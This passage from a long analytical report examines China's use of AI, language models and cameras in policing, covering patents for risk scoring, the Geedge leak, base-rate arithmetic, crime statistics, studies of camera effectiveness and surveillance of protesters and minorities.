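Language models could change ratings substantially because much of what the police know is in written notes, such as an officer's account of a family argument or a grid worker's report about a tenant. Older software had trouble using such notes unless someone sorted them into categories. A language model can read thousands of them and pick out mentions of a threat, a debt or a trip to Beijing. It can also misread a joke as a threat, and the officer who reads its summary may never check the original note.

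The announcements do not show whether or how often this happens. Connecting a chatbot to a police database in a few weeks is quite easy, but testing whether its risk assessments are correct would take months or years, because the police would have to wait to see what people did. Ryan and colleagues think the use of generative AI in city management systems is at a fairly early stage.

Some police uses of DeepSeek do not involve rating people. In Yongchuan, a district of Chongqing, police use it to answer residents' questions, such as how to replace an identity card or move a car that is blocking theirs. An officer told a local newspaper in 2025 that the service had cut queues by nearly 40 per cent. *How Does DeepSeek Empower the Modernization of Public Security Work* (Lin, 2025), a paper from the People's Public Security University, also begins with the problems of slow responses and inefficient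 services. A county police chief may find such a service more useful than a doubtful forecast.

Prisons have gone further towards individual ratings. According to Ryan and colleagues, Fujian's prison administration said in March 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to combine prisoners' characteristics, communications, family backgrounds and risk reports, and to model how prisoners might change. A company called Tipsoft advertises scores for how dangerous and how "vicious" a prisoner is, and how hard he will be to reform. Prison staff can compare a score with what they know from seeing the prisoner every day, but a police officer who receives an alert about a stranger has no such knowledge to check it against.

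### Vital signs at the June 2026 expo

In June 2026, manufacturers at a police and anti-terrorism equipment exhibition in Beijing demonstrated equipment that was supposed to help police assess suspects' health, mental state and risk level, according to *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026).

Tiandy, a camera maker from Tianjin, showed a camera that estimates heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and blood flow for up to six people at once if they stand in front of it for about ten seconds. The company said the results were more than 90 per cent accurate and recommended the camera for areas where people wait to be interrogated. The camera could protect detainees by warning staff that one was falling ill. Tiandy said the system could also report officers who broke the rules, for example by questioning someone alone.

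Tiandy's 90 per cent accuracy figure is for vital signs. Zhang reports no accuracy figure for the claims about risk, and measuring someone's pulse correctly is very different from assessing how dangerous he is. A waiting area outside an interrogation room must be an especially bad place to assess this, since most people there, including innocent ones, will be frightened. A practised offender may be calmer than a teenager who has never spoken to a police officer.

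### What the patents would measure

The most detailed public criteria for rating people come from patents filed in 2025. The China Media Project describes one from the Southwestern University of Political Science and Law in Chongqing, which is aimed specifically at petitioners. Sensors and cameras in places where citizens meet officials would look for signs of strong emotion, such as raised voices and angry faces, and warn the police. The system would also use "life observations", and would treat people as high-risk for reasons that include:

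- posting inflammatory comments on social media more than three times in a month
- going more than a year without steady work, or having no social security
- being homeless, or not leaving home for seven days or more

The rule about comments would mostly measure how often someone complains in public and how easily officials take offence. A petitioner who posts once a week about his demolished house would reach four posts in a month without threatening anyone. The rule could also miss someone who plans an attack and posts nothing.

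The work rule would measure poverty and insecure employment. Many people without steady jobs drive for delivery apps, work on building sites or look after a parent. Petitioners may also get extra points because they petitioned, since petitioning can take years and people can lose their jobs over it.

A person might stay home for seven days because of depression, but also because of flu, a broken leg, a new baby or remote work. Some petitioners might be home because the authorities are keeping them there. Kang reports that China's surveillance system confines some people labelled as troublemakers to their homes. Software that flags long stays at home could then count this confinement as evidence that the person is dangerous. Going out could also look suspicious, since Xinjiang's software alerted police when people it had already flagged went out at night.

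The same problem affects the emotion sensors. A petitioner who waits six hours and is then told he is in the wrong office will probably raise his voice. The sensors would correctly detect anger, but the official he is dealing with might have caused it.

Guizhou Normal University filed a patent in August 2025 for a system that would use OpenAI's GPT models as the "core reasoning tool" for predicting "social governance incidents". The system would base its predictions on a person's criminal record, drug use, serious mental illness, tense family relationships, personality, long-term emotional state and "degree of exposure to negative cultural influences".

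Some of these factors are more sensible than the Chongqing criteria. A recent conviction for violence is some evidence that a person may be violent again. But a criminal record could also be for a minor theft 20 years ago, and the China Media Project notes that a person's family relationships may be tense because a parent or spouse is abusive. The victim and the abuser would both count as having tense relationships, even if only the abuser is dangerous.

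Mental illness is a particularly problematic risk factor because the police can use only the diagnoses they know about, so the system would mostly flag people who had sought help. If patients learn that seeing a psychiatrist can raise their risk rating, some will avoid treatment, and they may be among those who need it most.

"Negative cultural influences" could mean almost anything, and the China Media Project reports that the patent does not explain how to collect data on them. A language model asked to rate a person's exposure from one to ten would still produce a rating. It could probably also write a convincing explanation, which might make a guess look like a finding.

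Another patent, from Henan's state-owned Songshan Laboratory, describes a system that would combine social media, government records and video to track groups that include migrant workers and people on parole. A subsidiary of China Telecom proposed in a patent to use phone locations to forecast residents' behaviour and social risks. Universities and companies may file patents to meet research targets or gain prestige, so the filings are better evidence of what the inventors thought officials might like than of what the police are doing.

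### The Geedge leak

Leaked files from Geedge Networks, which sells internet monitoring and censorship equipment, are better evidence of what developers tried to build. The files appeared online in September 2025, and Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein analysed them for the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security. *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk* (Barnes, 2026) reported their findings in The New York Times on 1 June.

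Geedge's researchers explored using large language models to analyze huge amounts of intercepted data, including location histories, browsing and social ties. They discussed linking people's physical movements to their online activity in real time. That activity included the films and books people chose, according to NE Herald's summary of the findings, *Marvel-style algorithm Chinese firm's AI could flag critics before they speak*. The researchers wanted to profile people deemed "harmful" and predict what they might do next, and with whom.

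In 2024 the project ran short of computing power. Large models need graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once, and American export restrictions had made the best ones hard to get. The researchers wrote of "GPU limitations" and then returned to an older method, the knowledge graph. They also looked for ways to get more from the Nvidia A800 chips they already had, including fine-tuning (adapting an existing model instead of training a new one).

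A knowledge graph stores people, places and things as points, and the relationships between them as links. It might record that Li called Chen, that Chen rents a certain flat, and that Zhao receives parcels there. An officer investigating Li could find Zhao through Chen's address. Following these links takes far less computing power than running a large model over everyone's browsing history. But the graph contains only the kinds of links that someone has decided to record, and a link between two people does not show what either will do.

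Benson and Goldstein conclude that the chip shortage slowed Geedge down. The timing and the researchers' complaint about GPUs support this. But a company might also choose knowledge graphs because they are cheap and easy for police to check. Benson and Goldstein use the case to argue for stricter export controls, so they have some reason to emphasise the shortage.

The files stop in 2024. Smaller, more efficient models have improved a great deal since then, and Geedge may have returned to its original plan. Benson and Goldstein acknowledge that the system's current abilities are unclear and that its predictions may be less accurate than the designers hoped. The leak shows that a Chinese company seriously tried to predict political behaviour, but not that it succeeded.

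### Why future attackers are so hard to find

Even accurate software would struggle to identify future attackers, because there are so few of them. Suppose a city has 10 million people, 100 of whom will attack strangers in the coming year. If the software flags 90 per cent of the attackers and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 other people.

The system would flag 90 of the 100 attackers and miss the other ten. It would also wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of the other 9,999,900 people, or about 10,000, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

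The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here s is the share of attackers the software catches, f is the share of other people it wrongly flags, and p is the share of the population who are attackers. With s = 0.9, f = 0.001 and p = 0.00001, about 0.9 per cent of the people the software flags are attackers.

Even if engineers cut the false-positive rate to a tenth of its former level, the software would still produce 1,000 false flags for every 90 correct ones. For half the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one person in 111,000. The example also overstates the share of flags that would be correct, because it assumes a rate of future attackers that would mean 14,000 across China, surely far more than there really are.

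The software seems unlikely to become highly accurate at predicting who will attack, because a model has to learn from past attackers, who are few and have little in common. Some future attackers may decide to act only after a divorce or job loss that has not happened yet. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) calls human unpredictability the Party's "Achilles' heel", especially when officials' blunders cause economic or personal distress.

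The same software would be much better at predicting more common behaviour. The numbers in this table are invented, and the error rates in each row are the same as before.

| What the police want to predict | People who will do it, out of 10 million | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking strangers | 100 | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Travelling to petition in Beijing | 10,000 | 9,000 | About 10,000 | 47% |
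| Letting fraudsters use their bank accounts | 100,000 | 90,000 | About 9,900 | 90% |

Petitioners are also easier to predict than attackers because many have petitioned before and they have to travel to a known place. A system that the police buy after a street attack may therefore be much better at finding petitioners than attackers.

### When a rough filter still helps

Police can still use flags to narrow a search without treating them as proof. In the city of 10 million, the software cuts the number of people to consider to about 10,000, including 90 of the 100 future attackers. A person on the list is nearly 900 times as likely to become an attacker as the average resident, which would be an extraordinarily good result for a filter.

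If each visit took 20 minutes, 20 community workers could finish the list in about a month. Most visits would be unnecessary, but some might help a person with a debt, a custody dispute or an untreated illness. If the visits dissuaded even one in ten of the future attackers they reached, they would prevent nine attacks. Such visits would resemble the search for dangerous disputes that Wang Xiaohong ordered after the 2024 killings.

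The argument depends on the police keeping their follow-up light. If they detain everyone on the list, they lock up about 10,000 harmless people to stop 90 attackers. Less drastic measures can also do a lot of damage. A man who is wrongly flagged might lose his job because officers keep visiting his workplace, which would give him a new grievance.

Officials also have reasons to follow up more intensively. An officer will probably be in serious trouble for clearing a man who later kills someone, but will rarely suffer for leaving a harmless man on the list. In Xinjiang, the app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and an official told Human Rights Watch that local areas had arrest quotas.

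A second check also has to tell the two groups apart. If community workers kept 80 per cent of the real attackers on the list and cleared 95 per cent of the others, 72 attackers and 500 harmless people would remain, so about seven in eight people on the list would still be harmless. Real visits would probably be much less accurate, because workers cannot tell from a home visit whether someone will carry out an attack months later.

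The filter also fails when it flags more people than officials can check. The Xinjiang official said he and his colleagues could never have finished their tasks if they had taken them all seriously. When the platform lost track of a villager, they went to his home and asked whether he had been working in the fields for the last few days. If he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine, so an attacker could have passed the check by lying.

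## Whether the upgrade reduces crime

Recorded crime in China has fallen steeply since 2023, and officials give AI much of the credit. Police recorded about a quarter fewer criminal cases in 2024 than in 2023, according to Xinhua's *China sees 25.7-pct drop in criminal cases in 2024* (2025). The number fell by another 12.8 per cent in 2025. A Xinhua report from the January 2026 conference on political and legal work, carried by Huanqiu, describes the 2025 total as the lowest this century. Together, these declines mean about 35 per cent fewer cases in 2025 than in 2023. *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, calls AI "a main driver" of the country's growing safety.

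Criminal cases continued to fall in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China sees further gains in public safety as criminal cases fall* (2026). Public-order cases, minor offences that police can punish without a criminal trial, also fell.

| Period | Criminal cases | Public-order cases | Theft, robbery and fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −25.7% | Largely unchanged | No figure announced with the total |
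| 2025 | −12.8% | −3.5% | −21.2% |
| First half of 2026 | −16.5% | −11.3% | −38.9% |

The 2026 figure in the last column leaves out phone and online fraud, and the 2025 figure probably does too.

The breakdown by offence makes the official claim more plausible than the totals do. Bernama's *China records 12.8 pct drop in criminal cases* (2026) reports that serious violent crime fell by only 4.7 per cent in 2025, far less than theft and robbery. Cameras would be expected to produce roughly this pattern, because studies in other countries have found that they reduce property crime more than violence. In the first half of 2026, police opened 307,000 cases of theft, robbery and traditional fraud, about 195,000 fewer than a year earlier, according to 张 (Zhang Rui, 2026) in *公安部：上半年我国刑事案件、治安案件数量分别同比下降16.5%、11.3%*. At the press conference covered in that article, the ministry also announced that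 homicides were at a record low.

### Other explanations for the fall

The largest drop came too early for the upgrade to have caused much of it. In 2024 Wang was still telling police forces to modernise, and most of the camera tenders described earlier date from 2025 or 2026. If the new equipment were the main cause, the fall should have started small and grown as local governments installed more. The upgrade may have contributed to the faster decline in 2026. Police were using older AI well before 2024, so Beijing Review could be right about AI in general even if the new cameras have made little difference so far.

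A crackdown on fraud is a better candidate to explain the fall in recorded crime in 2024. According to *Does commerce promote theft?*, a study of theft in Beijing, theft was the most common recorded crime in China from 1978 to 2019, and fraud overtook it in 2020. A change in fraud can therefore substantially change the national total. In July 2023 Chinese police began a campaign against scam centres in northern Myanmar, and 2024 was its first full year. By January 2025, China had taken custody of more than 49,000 suspects, and a year later officials put the number at 57,000. A scam caller can have dozens of victims, so arrests on this scale could prevent many crimes even if police installed no new cameras.

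But it is hard to say how much of the fall this explains. In January 2025, the ministry said only that it had curbed the rise in telecom and online fraud, and the run of monthly falls it now publicises began in October 2025. If fraud was levelling off in 2024, something else must account for much of that year's drop in crime. Settling this would require annual figures for fraud cases, counted in the same way as the total.

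Crime can also fall this fast without a campaign like China's. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Homicide Likely Reaching a New Historic Low* (2026) reports that homicides in large American cities fell by 18 per cent in the first half of 2026, and that nine of the 13 offences it tracks declined. American police use cameras and AI too, but the United States has no national programme like Wang's. The fall in China's crime may have causes other than policing, such as changes in how people work, shop and pay.

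The police also record the crime figures by which they are judged. An officer who records a stolen phone as lost, or talks a victim out of making a complaint, improves his station's figures. Officers can also treat a borderline theft as a public-order case, which would remove it from the criminal total. A constant level of under-recording would not produce a fall in recorded crime, but pressure to show results from a new campaign could make under-recording more common while the campaign is supposed to be working. None of this proves that under-recording rose after 2023.

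Some of the decline in crime is probably real. Homicides are harder to hide than thefts, so the record low in homicides is more credible than most of the other figures. China Daily's *China's procuratorates bolster juvenile crime prevention* (2026) reports that prosecutors reviewed 39,000 juvenile cases in the first half of the year, 10.3 per cent fewer than a year earlier, after a 9.8 per cent fall in 2025. Prosecutors' figures are only a partial check on police data, because prosecutors mostly depend on the police to send them cases.

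Officials also cite a survey in which 98.23 per cent of people said they felt safe in 2025. Feeling safe has value in itself, but the survey doesn't measure crime, and cameras can make people feel safer without preventing any. *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities* compared camera purchases by Chinese governments from 2013 to 2017 with a national household survey. A 10 per cent increase in camera spending per resident was associated with a 0.2-unit rise in how safe people felt. The University of Oxford's *Surveillance cameras boost locals' sense of safety*, a summary of the research, adds that cameras reassured migrants only if they had strong social ties.

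### What studies of cameras have found

Comparing cities is a weak test of whether cameras reduce crime. In 2020 Comparitech found that cities with more cameras had barely less crime, according to the South China Morning Post's *Surveillance state*. But a city with a lot of crime has more reason to buy cameras, which could hide a real benefit. Comparing the same place before and after an installation can exaggerate the benefit, because officials often buy cameras after an unusually bad year, and crime would probably have fallen the next year anyway. Alexandrie's *Surveillance cameras and crime*, a review of the research, warns that this "regression towards the mean" can look like deterrence.

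In *Keeping an eye on the villain*, the main study of China, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both problems. They used data from 2014 to 2019 and looked at which cities already had camera manufacturers. Cities with a local manufacturer tend to install more cameras, partly for reasons unrelated to their crime rates, so the researchers used this extra supply to estimate the cameras' own effect on crime. Crime fell significantly faster in cities with denser camera networks, and the effect was stronger for crimes committed in public view.

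This method works only if having a local camera manufacturer affects crime through cameras alone. That is debatable, because cities with electronics companies may also have better jobs, richer governments and more capable police. But the effect was stronger on visible crimes, which makes the result more convincing because prosperity would not obviously reduce street theft more than hidden offences. Overall, this is good evidence that the first-generation network reduced crime, and it supports the government's case.

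Ma and colleagues also estimate that preventing one crime cost about $6,373. Yaodu's spending of Rmb900,000 would match that figure if its 175 cameras prevented about 21 crimes over their lifetime, a modest target for a town. But the estimate is for adding cameras where there were few, and replacing an old camera with a more capable one probably prevents fewer additional crimes.

Studies elsewhere have found that cameras reduce crime by up to about a quarter, though the effect varies a lot between places. In Stockholm, the authorities introduced cameras at different subway stations at different times between 2006 and 2008, so Priks could compare stations that had cameras with stations that did not have them yet. Crime fell by about 25 per cent at stations in the city centre, or almost three crimes per station each month, but did not fall at stations on the outskirts. *Cameras are good!*,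 a 2026 newsletter by an economist who studies crime, cites a 20 per cent reduction from police-monitored cameras in Montevideo, with no sign that offenders moved to other streets.

Other results are less encouraging. In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe found a 13 per cent reduction in crime overall, but serious crime did not fall in the target areas of four camera sites. *The crime-reduction effects of open-street CCTV in South Korea* found no significant average effect on either serious crime or disorder, though some locations did better than others.

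*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019), the best-known attempt to combine such results, covers 40 years of research. According to Security World Market's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought*, the review found that cameras tended to reduce property, vehicle and drug crime, but not violence or disorder. The evidence for city centres was weak and depended on which results the researchers chose from each study. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, gives this one a confidence rating of "low". The review's general conclusion is nevertheless consistent with the better individual studies, including the one from China.

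All of this research is about the effect of having cameras, mostly ordinary ones. Chinese local governments are now mostly buying vision-language models or behaviour alerts for cameras they already have, and no published study appears to measure how these additions affect crime.

### What better software could add

Cameras can reduce crime by deterring people, alerting the police to crimes in progress, or helping them solve crimes afterwards. The evidence is strongest for deterrence, where new software may matter least.

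*The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (Gómez, Mejía and Tobón, 2020) reports that crimes and arrests both fell after cameras were installed in Medellín, Colombia, where chance played a large part in deciding which places got them. The city had not increased its capacity to monitor the footage, and prosecutors could not use it. Offenders evidently stayed away because they saw or heard about the cameras and expected to be caught. Priks also attributes the drop in Stockholm to deterrence because it was immediate.

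If a camera can deter thieves even when nobody watches it, better analysis of its footage may not deter them further, because they can't see the upgrade. The upgrade may deter them later if they hear that more of their friends are being arrested or read news about the new AI, which Chinese police publicise. But this effect would build up slowly and would depend on the police catching more people.

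AI has a better chance of helping with crimes in progress. In a later review of 76 studies, summarised by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, cameras operated by security staff produced the biggest reductions in crime. Most cameras have nobody watching them, because a city can't hire enough people. Software that checks every camera and sends suspicious clips to an officer could extend some of that benefit to the whole network. This is probably the best argument that the upgrade will reduce crime. The software would still have to keep false alarms to a tolerable number, and a patrol would have to be close enough to respond. The staff in those studies may also have used judgement that the software lacks.

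An experiment with ordinary cameras gives only modest grounds for optimism that the upgrade will help police solve crimes. In *The effect of public surveillance cameras on crime clearance rates*, Jung and Wheeler (2019) found that cameras in Dallas helped police solve crimes, but mostly thefts and only close to the camera. They thought the cameras were probably not a cost-effective way to solve crimes. Text search might improve on that result, since some cases fail because no officer has time to watch the recordings. Faster searching won't help if the camera was pointing the wrong way or the thief wore a mask.

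### Results from Kunshan and Hangzhou

The most detailed police results come from Kunshan, a rich city next to Shanghai. In May 2024 its police set up an "AI police" team of 35 officers. By January 2025, according to China Daily, the team had helped solve 609 telecom and online fraud cases and recovered Rmb32.47 million, or about Rmb53,000 per case. In one case, officers traced a victim's money and stopped the delivery of Rmb500,000 within ten minutes, located a suspected hideout abroad within eight hours, and arrested nine people within three days.

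Speed matters in fraud cases because criminals move the money quickly, so these results are believable and useful to victims. But they come from tracing payments after a crime and seem to have depended little on cameras. A deputy captain said efficiency had improved more than fivefold but did not explain what he was measuring. To judge the claim, one would need to know how many similar cases Kunshan solved in the previous eight months, how many the team tried and failed to solve, and what 35 extra officers could have done with ordinary software. The cases counted as "assisted" could also include some that detectives would have solved anyway.

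Hefei, the capital of Anhui, uses AI to try to prevent scams. Its system has made nearly six million automatic calls to warn people about them. A police official said the city had prevented nearly three million people from becoming victims in 2024, which would be almost a third of its roughly ten million residents. The figure presumably counts people who received warnings, most of whom would not have lost money.

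The ministry runs similar models nationally to detect signs of fraud, such as repeated video calls from strangers or silent calls that record the person who answers, and sends warnings to local police. In the first half of 2026, officers met 2.93 million people to talk them out of suspicious payments. These predictions are useful because police act before the victim sends the money, and a wrong warning usually just annoys someone for a few minutes. The program may well have reduced fraud, but it provides very little evidence about AI on street cameras.

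For cameras, the main result is that industry executives told Olcott the upgrade saved time in Hangzhou, though they didn't say how many hours. Even a large saving would reduce crime only if officers used the time well. If text search cuts a ten-hour review to one hour, the police might use the extra time to solve more burglaries, search for more trivial offences or finish their paperwork. A useful study would compare similar police stations with and without the upgrade, counting both the cases they solved and the hours they spent.

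Hangzhou also has a new police unit that patrols around West Lake, its most famous tourist site, with robot dogs, drones and unmanned vehicles. *AI police enhance safety at West Lake* (2026), on the city government's website, credits the unit with a new level of safety. But the unit started work only in late March, about a week before the holiday the article describes, so it was too soon to know whether the patrols had made the area safer.

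A less glamorous example from the city is more persuasive. 谷 and 李 (Gu Yaya and Li Jie, 2026), writing for a Zhejiang legal newspaper, describe an apartment building in Qiantang district where tenants kept calling the police about rent refunds. A police platform flagged the pattern, which only required detecting several similar calls from one address. Officers then brought the company together with market regulators and neighbourhood officials, and they settled the disputes in three days. No one can prove that any of these arguments would have turned violent, but the tenants had a real problem and the police helped solve it.

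Local governments could measure the upgrade's effect on crime much more cheaply. They are upgrading in stages, as Stockholm did, so they could compare crime in districts that already have the new software with crime in districts that will get it a year later. The comparison would be fairest if they chose the order of the upgrades by lottery. Anting has published the location of every camera in its project, so a researcher with access to police crime records could also compare individual junctions. However, the police may not want to publish disappointing results.

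### Attackers who are on no list

Preventing sudden attacks on strangers was supposedly one of the upgrade's main purposes, and it is also the hardest test. Street cameras could detect some warning signs, such as a man taking out a knife before he reaches a crowd, pacing outside a school for an hour, or driving repeatedly around a square. The knife would justify an immediate alarm, but a parent who has arrived early might also pace outside a school, and a driver looking for parking might also circle a square.

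Cameras would often have nothing to detect before an attack. An ordinary camera can't see a knife in a bag, and a former student walking into his old college looks like any other visitor. A car used in an attack looks like any other car until it leaves the road. At 60 kilometres an hour it then covers 50 metres in three seconds, so even an instant alert would reach the police too late to save the first victims. Concrete posts around the square would do more to protect people.

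Some manufacturers want machines to respond without waiting for the police. *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026) reports that one company at a September 2026 exhibition in Jiangsu showed a robot dog that fires a net at a person who raises a knife. The robot might save lives if it were nearby. But a raised knife usually means that the attack has begun, so the robot is reacting quickly to a crime rather than predicting it. It would also have to distinguish an attacker from a street cook or an actor.

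Once an attack is under way, better cameras could help dispatchers send ambulances to the right entrance. They could also help officers see which way the attacker ran and find him before he reaches another crowd. Saving five minutes could save several people. These are good reasons to improve emergency response, but Wang promised policing that acts beforehand.

Deterrence is weakest against attackers who expect to die or don't care about prison, because they have little reason to avoid a camera. A pickpocket wants to get away with the money, so the risk of arrest matters to him. This difference may be one reason why studies find a smaller effect on violence than on theft.

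Cameras do nothing about the mental health crisis behind the attacks. Experts cited by Olcott think a weakening economy and the pandemic lockdowns made that crisis worse. Psychiatric care, help with debts and fair treatment of complaints might ease it, and so might the search for dangerous disputes that Wang ordered after the 2024 killings.

It will be difficult to tell whether the upgrade has worked. A record low in homicides doesn't show that it has, since attacks on strangers are a small share of killings and could rise while the total falls. These attacks are also so rare that the annual count varies widely by chance. If China averaged ten a year and nothing changed, the count would be between six and 14 in about five years out of six. A drop from ten to seven would therefore be almost no evidence that the ministry's new cameras had worked.

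## Use against protest and dissent

Attacks on strangers are so rare that it may take years to learn whether better cameras prevent them. Protests are much more common, and economists who tested whether police technology reduces them found that it does, with some qualifications.

Evidence that police use the technology for political purposes varies in quality. Speeches, tenders and patents show only what officials, buyers or inventors intended. Evidence of actual use has to come from police records or from people whom the police traced, stopped or detained. Most of this evidence concerns Xinjiang and Tibet, or phones and identity checks more than street cameras.

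### What officials say they want

Some police leaders state political aims openly. Jiangxi's police chief, Yuan Qinhua, put political risks first in his 2024 pledge and singled out the internet and universities. The focus on universities suggests more concern about protest than about crimes such as theft, since students have led protests in China before, most famously in 1989.

The South China Morning Post also quotes an official surnamed Qi, who told the capital's delegation that Beijing should uphold "the security bottom line of not having large-scale public gatherings". Qi presumably meant gatherings without official approval, since the city hosts concerts and football matches. Police with this aim need to learn of a crowd while it is small, and they have little reason to wait and see whether it stays peaceful.

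*The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that officials' promotions depend partly on preventing or ending unrest. It also describes a budgetary motive for buying surveillance equipment, since an agency that doesn't spend its whole budget may get less the next year.

Xiqiao, the town that cited violent crime when it bought facial recognition cameras, also promised a "breakthrough in addressing the difficult problem of how to control people" in a document about its planned purchases, quoted by ChinaFile. The town made at least six purchases between 2006 and 2019, aiming to install at least 1,400 cameras. The police would have at least nine chances to photograph a visitor's face on the way up to the town's hilltop statue of Guanyin, a Buddhist figure, and a tenth camera was next to the statue's face.

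Both reasons are probably sincere, since the same office handled crime and petitioners and the cameras could help with each. In RAND's study of Chinese policing, Mei and her co-author also describe AI as a way for the Party to manage threats to "regime security". These statements are good evidence of motive, but they don't show that the police can prevent protests.

### Patents that look for unrest

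A patent from the Fujian Police Academy describes a system that would use sound, video and official reports to spot "potential mass incidents". According to the China Media Project, the academy is directly under the provincial government and does research to improve policing. It is therefore closer to possible users than most of the universities and companies that have filed similar patents.

To prevent a crush, software only has to measure how tightly people are packed. To find mass incidents, the academy's target, it has to distinguish a strike from a queue, and it would probably have to learn the difference from examples that police had labelled. If officers labelled 40 parents complaining outside a school as a mass incident, the software would learn to report similar groups of parents. The review of missed incidents could make this worse, because each correction would further train the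 software on what the police consider unrest.

A patent from Fujian Jieyun Software describes a system that would search video and audio from the authorities for "negative sentiment words" and signs of growing disputes. A Shenzhen company proposed monitoring social media for "negative sentiment" with one of Meta's Llama AI models, which anyone can download. The system's main stated uses are natural disasters and urban infrastructure, but the China Media Project points out that it could also monitor political unrest. For example, officials could use an angry post about a flooded underpass to identify a critic of the government as well as to find a blocked drain.

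### Procurement records from four regions

Some official vocabulary in China's border regions is much more explicit. Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, traced surveillance purchases in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong for C4ADS, a research group in Washington. The study covers 346,298 government procurement records, which Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, break down by region:

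| Region | Records | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | 165,940 | December 2013 to January 2026 |
| Xinjiang | 112,077 | September 2020 to April 2025 |
| Tibet | 41,729 | July 2019 to June 2025 |
| Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps | 21,572 | Probably June 2022 to April 2025 |
| Hong Kong | 5,880 | December 2019 to April 2025 |

The Corps is a paramilitary organisation that also runs companies and governs parts of Xinjiang. (The regional figures add up to 347,198, so either the total or one of the figures must be slightly wrong.)

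Most of these records have nothing to do with surveillance. To find those that do, C4ADS researchers compiled 165 Chinese terms, including "facial recognition", "biometrics" and "big data", and flagged any record that contained at least two (Introvigne 2026, *The Paper Trail of Repression*). They required two because a single term might come from a tender for school computers or traffic lights. In Xinjiang they flagged 368 contracts, or about 0.3 per cent of the records.

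The count could be too high or too low. It might include a hospital's contract for patient records that mentions biometrics and big data, and it might miss contracts from a police force that uses initials for sensitive words, as Shanghai's does. C4ADS acknowledges that the authorities may not publish the most sensitive contracts, and it calls comparisons between regions "indicative rather than definitive". The Xinjiang records begin in September 2020, so they leave out the equipment that officials bought at the height of the mass detentions, from 2017 to 2019.

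Kondi concludes that public security bureaus are the main buyers of surveillance equipment and that they are buying AI for biometric identification. Most projects rely on Chinese distributors, especially the three big telecommunications companies. In Xinjiang, however, public security bureaus were the listed buyers in only 55 of the 368 flagged contracts, or about 15 per cent. They could still be the largest single group of buyers there.

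The search terms are the most revealing part of the study, because they include names that officials give to people and campaigns. Tatlow and Feng list several:

- "11 types and 59 kinds of key persons"
- "Untrustworthy Persons"
- "Persons Who Went Abroad and Did Not Return"
- "Four Standards for Monks and Nuns"
- "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm"

The last term is hard to explain as ordinary crime prevention. The Han are China's ethnic majority, and an alarm for everyone else would go off because of people's ethnicity, whatever they were doing. But researchers searched for these terms, and the list alone doesn't show how many contracts contained each one or whether anyone installed such an alarm.

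Kondi links the targeting to the "Five Poisons", a Party label for groups it considers existential threats, including ethnic and religious minorities and democracy activists. She also found extensive surveillance in Inner Mongolia, although the label does not cover the region's Mongol population.

An earlier study by C4ADS (2026) found a 2024 contract in which the Yanqi Vocational Technical School, which the Corps runs in Xinjiang, specified a system to track students' movements, meals and curfew compliance in real time. Many boarding schools check that students keep to a curfew, but critics have described vocational schools in Xinjiang as places of indoctrination and detention, and the region's government records list ethnic identity as one trigger for surveillance.

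### What police have done with it

In November 2022, after a fire in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns. Many held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the White Paper protests their name. In December, The New York Times reported that police were using phone data and facial recognition to trace the participants. One man in Beijing had worn a balaclava and goggles and changed his jacket when he thought plainclothes officers were following him. Police phoned him the next day because his phone had been near the protest, and officers soon arrived at his home.

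The man's disguise may have worked against the cameras, but police could still trace his phone. His case is good evidence that police used surveillance against peaceful protesters. It is weaker evidence about the role of cameras and no evidence of prediction, because officers found him after the protest. The newer text search could make cameras more useful for finding protesters by letting an officer search, for example, for everyone carrying a blank sheet of paper near a certain junction.

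The record is much longer in Xinjiang, where police used a data platform to pick out people for detention. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student, set off an alarm at a shopping centre checkpoint there in the summer of 2019 when she scanned her identity card and looked into the camera. Guards pulled her aside. She then remembered that when she left her own police precinct, she usually got through by claiming she had forgotten her card and acting like a rich Han student who couldn't be bothered with security.

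Her trick worked on guards, who could decide whom to stop by appearance and manner, but the scanner checked her identity. Its alarm, which may have identified her correctly, stopped a student from walking around a shopping centre.

Police also searched phones. Human Rights Watch (2023) analysed about 1,400 phones that police in the region had flagged because of files on them. Nearly 42 per cent contained violent or gruesome material, 12 per cent contained common Islamic religious material, and 6 per cent contained openly political files, such as an anthem to "East Turkistan", a name some Uyghurs use for Xinjiang. Some of the flagged files showed crimes by Islamic State members, and about 4 per cent called for violence.

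These figures give some support to the official claim that the police were looking for terrorists. A few of the files would worry police anywhere. But watching a gruesome video doesn't mean someone is planning an attack, and a search that flags common religious material will catch many harmless believers. A leaked police database from Ürümqi, which The Intercept (2021) analysed, shows that police even flagged former residents as terrorists after they applied for asylum abroad.

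Police in Tibet arrested 97 people in 2025 under the Cybersecurity Law for livestreaming or posting videos in Tibetan, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), a monthly survey by an advocacy group. The police set up 27 task forces, and many Tibetans stopped posting out of fear. The arrests relied on online monitoring and had little to do with street cameras, which suggests that a local government trying to suppress dissent may get more from monitoring people's phones than from buying better cameras.

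### A system for tracking foreigners

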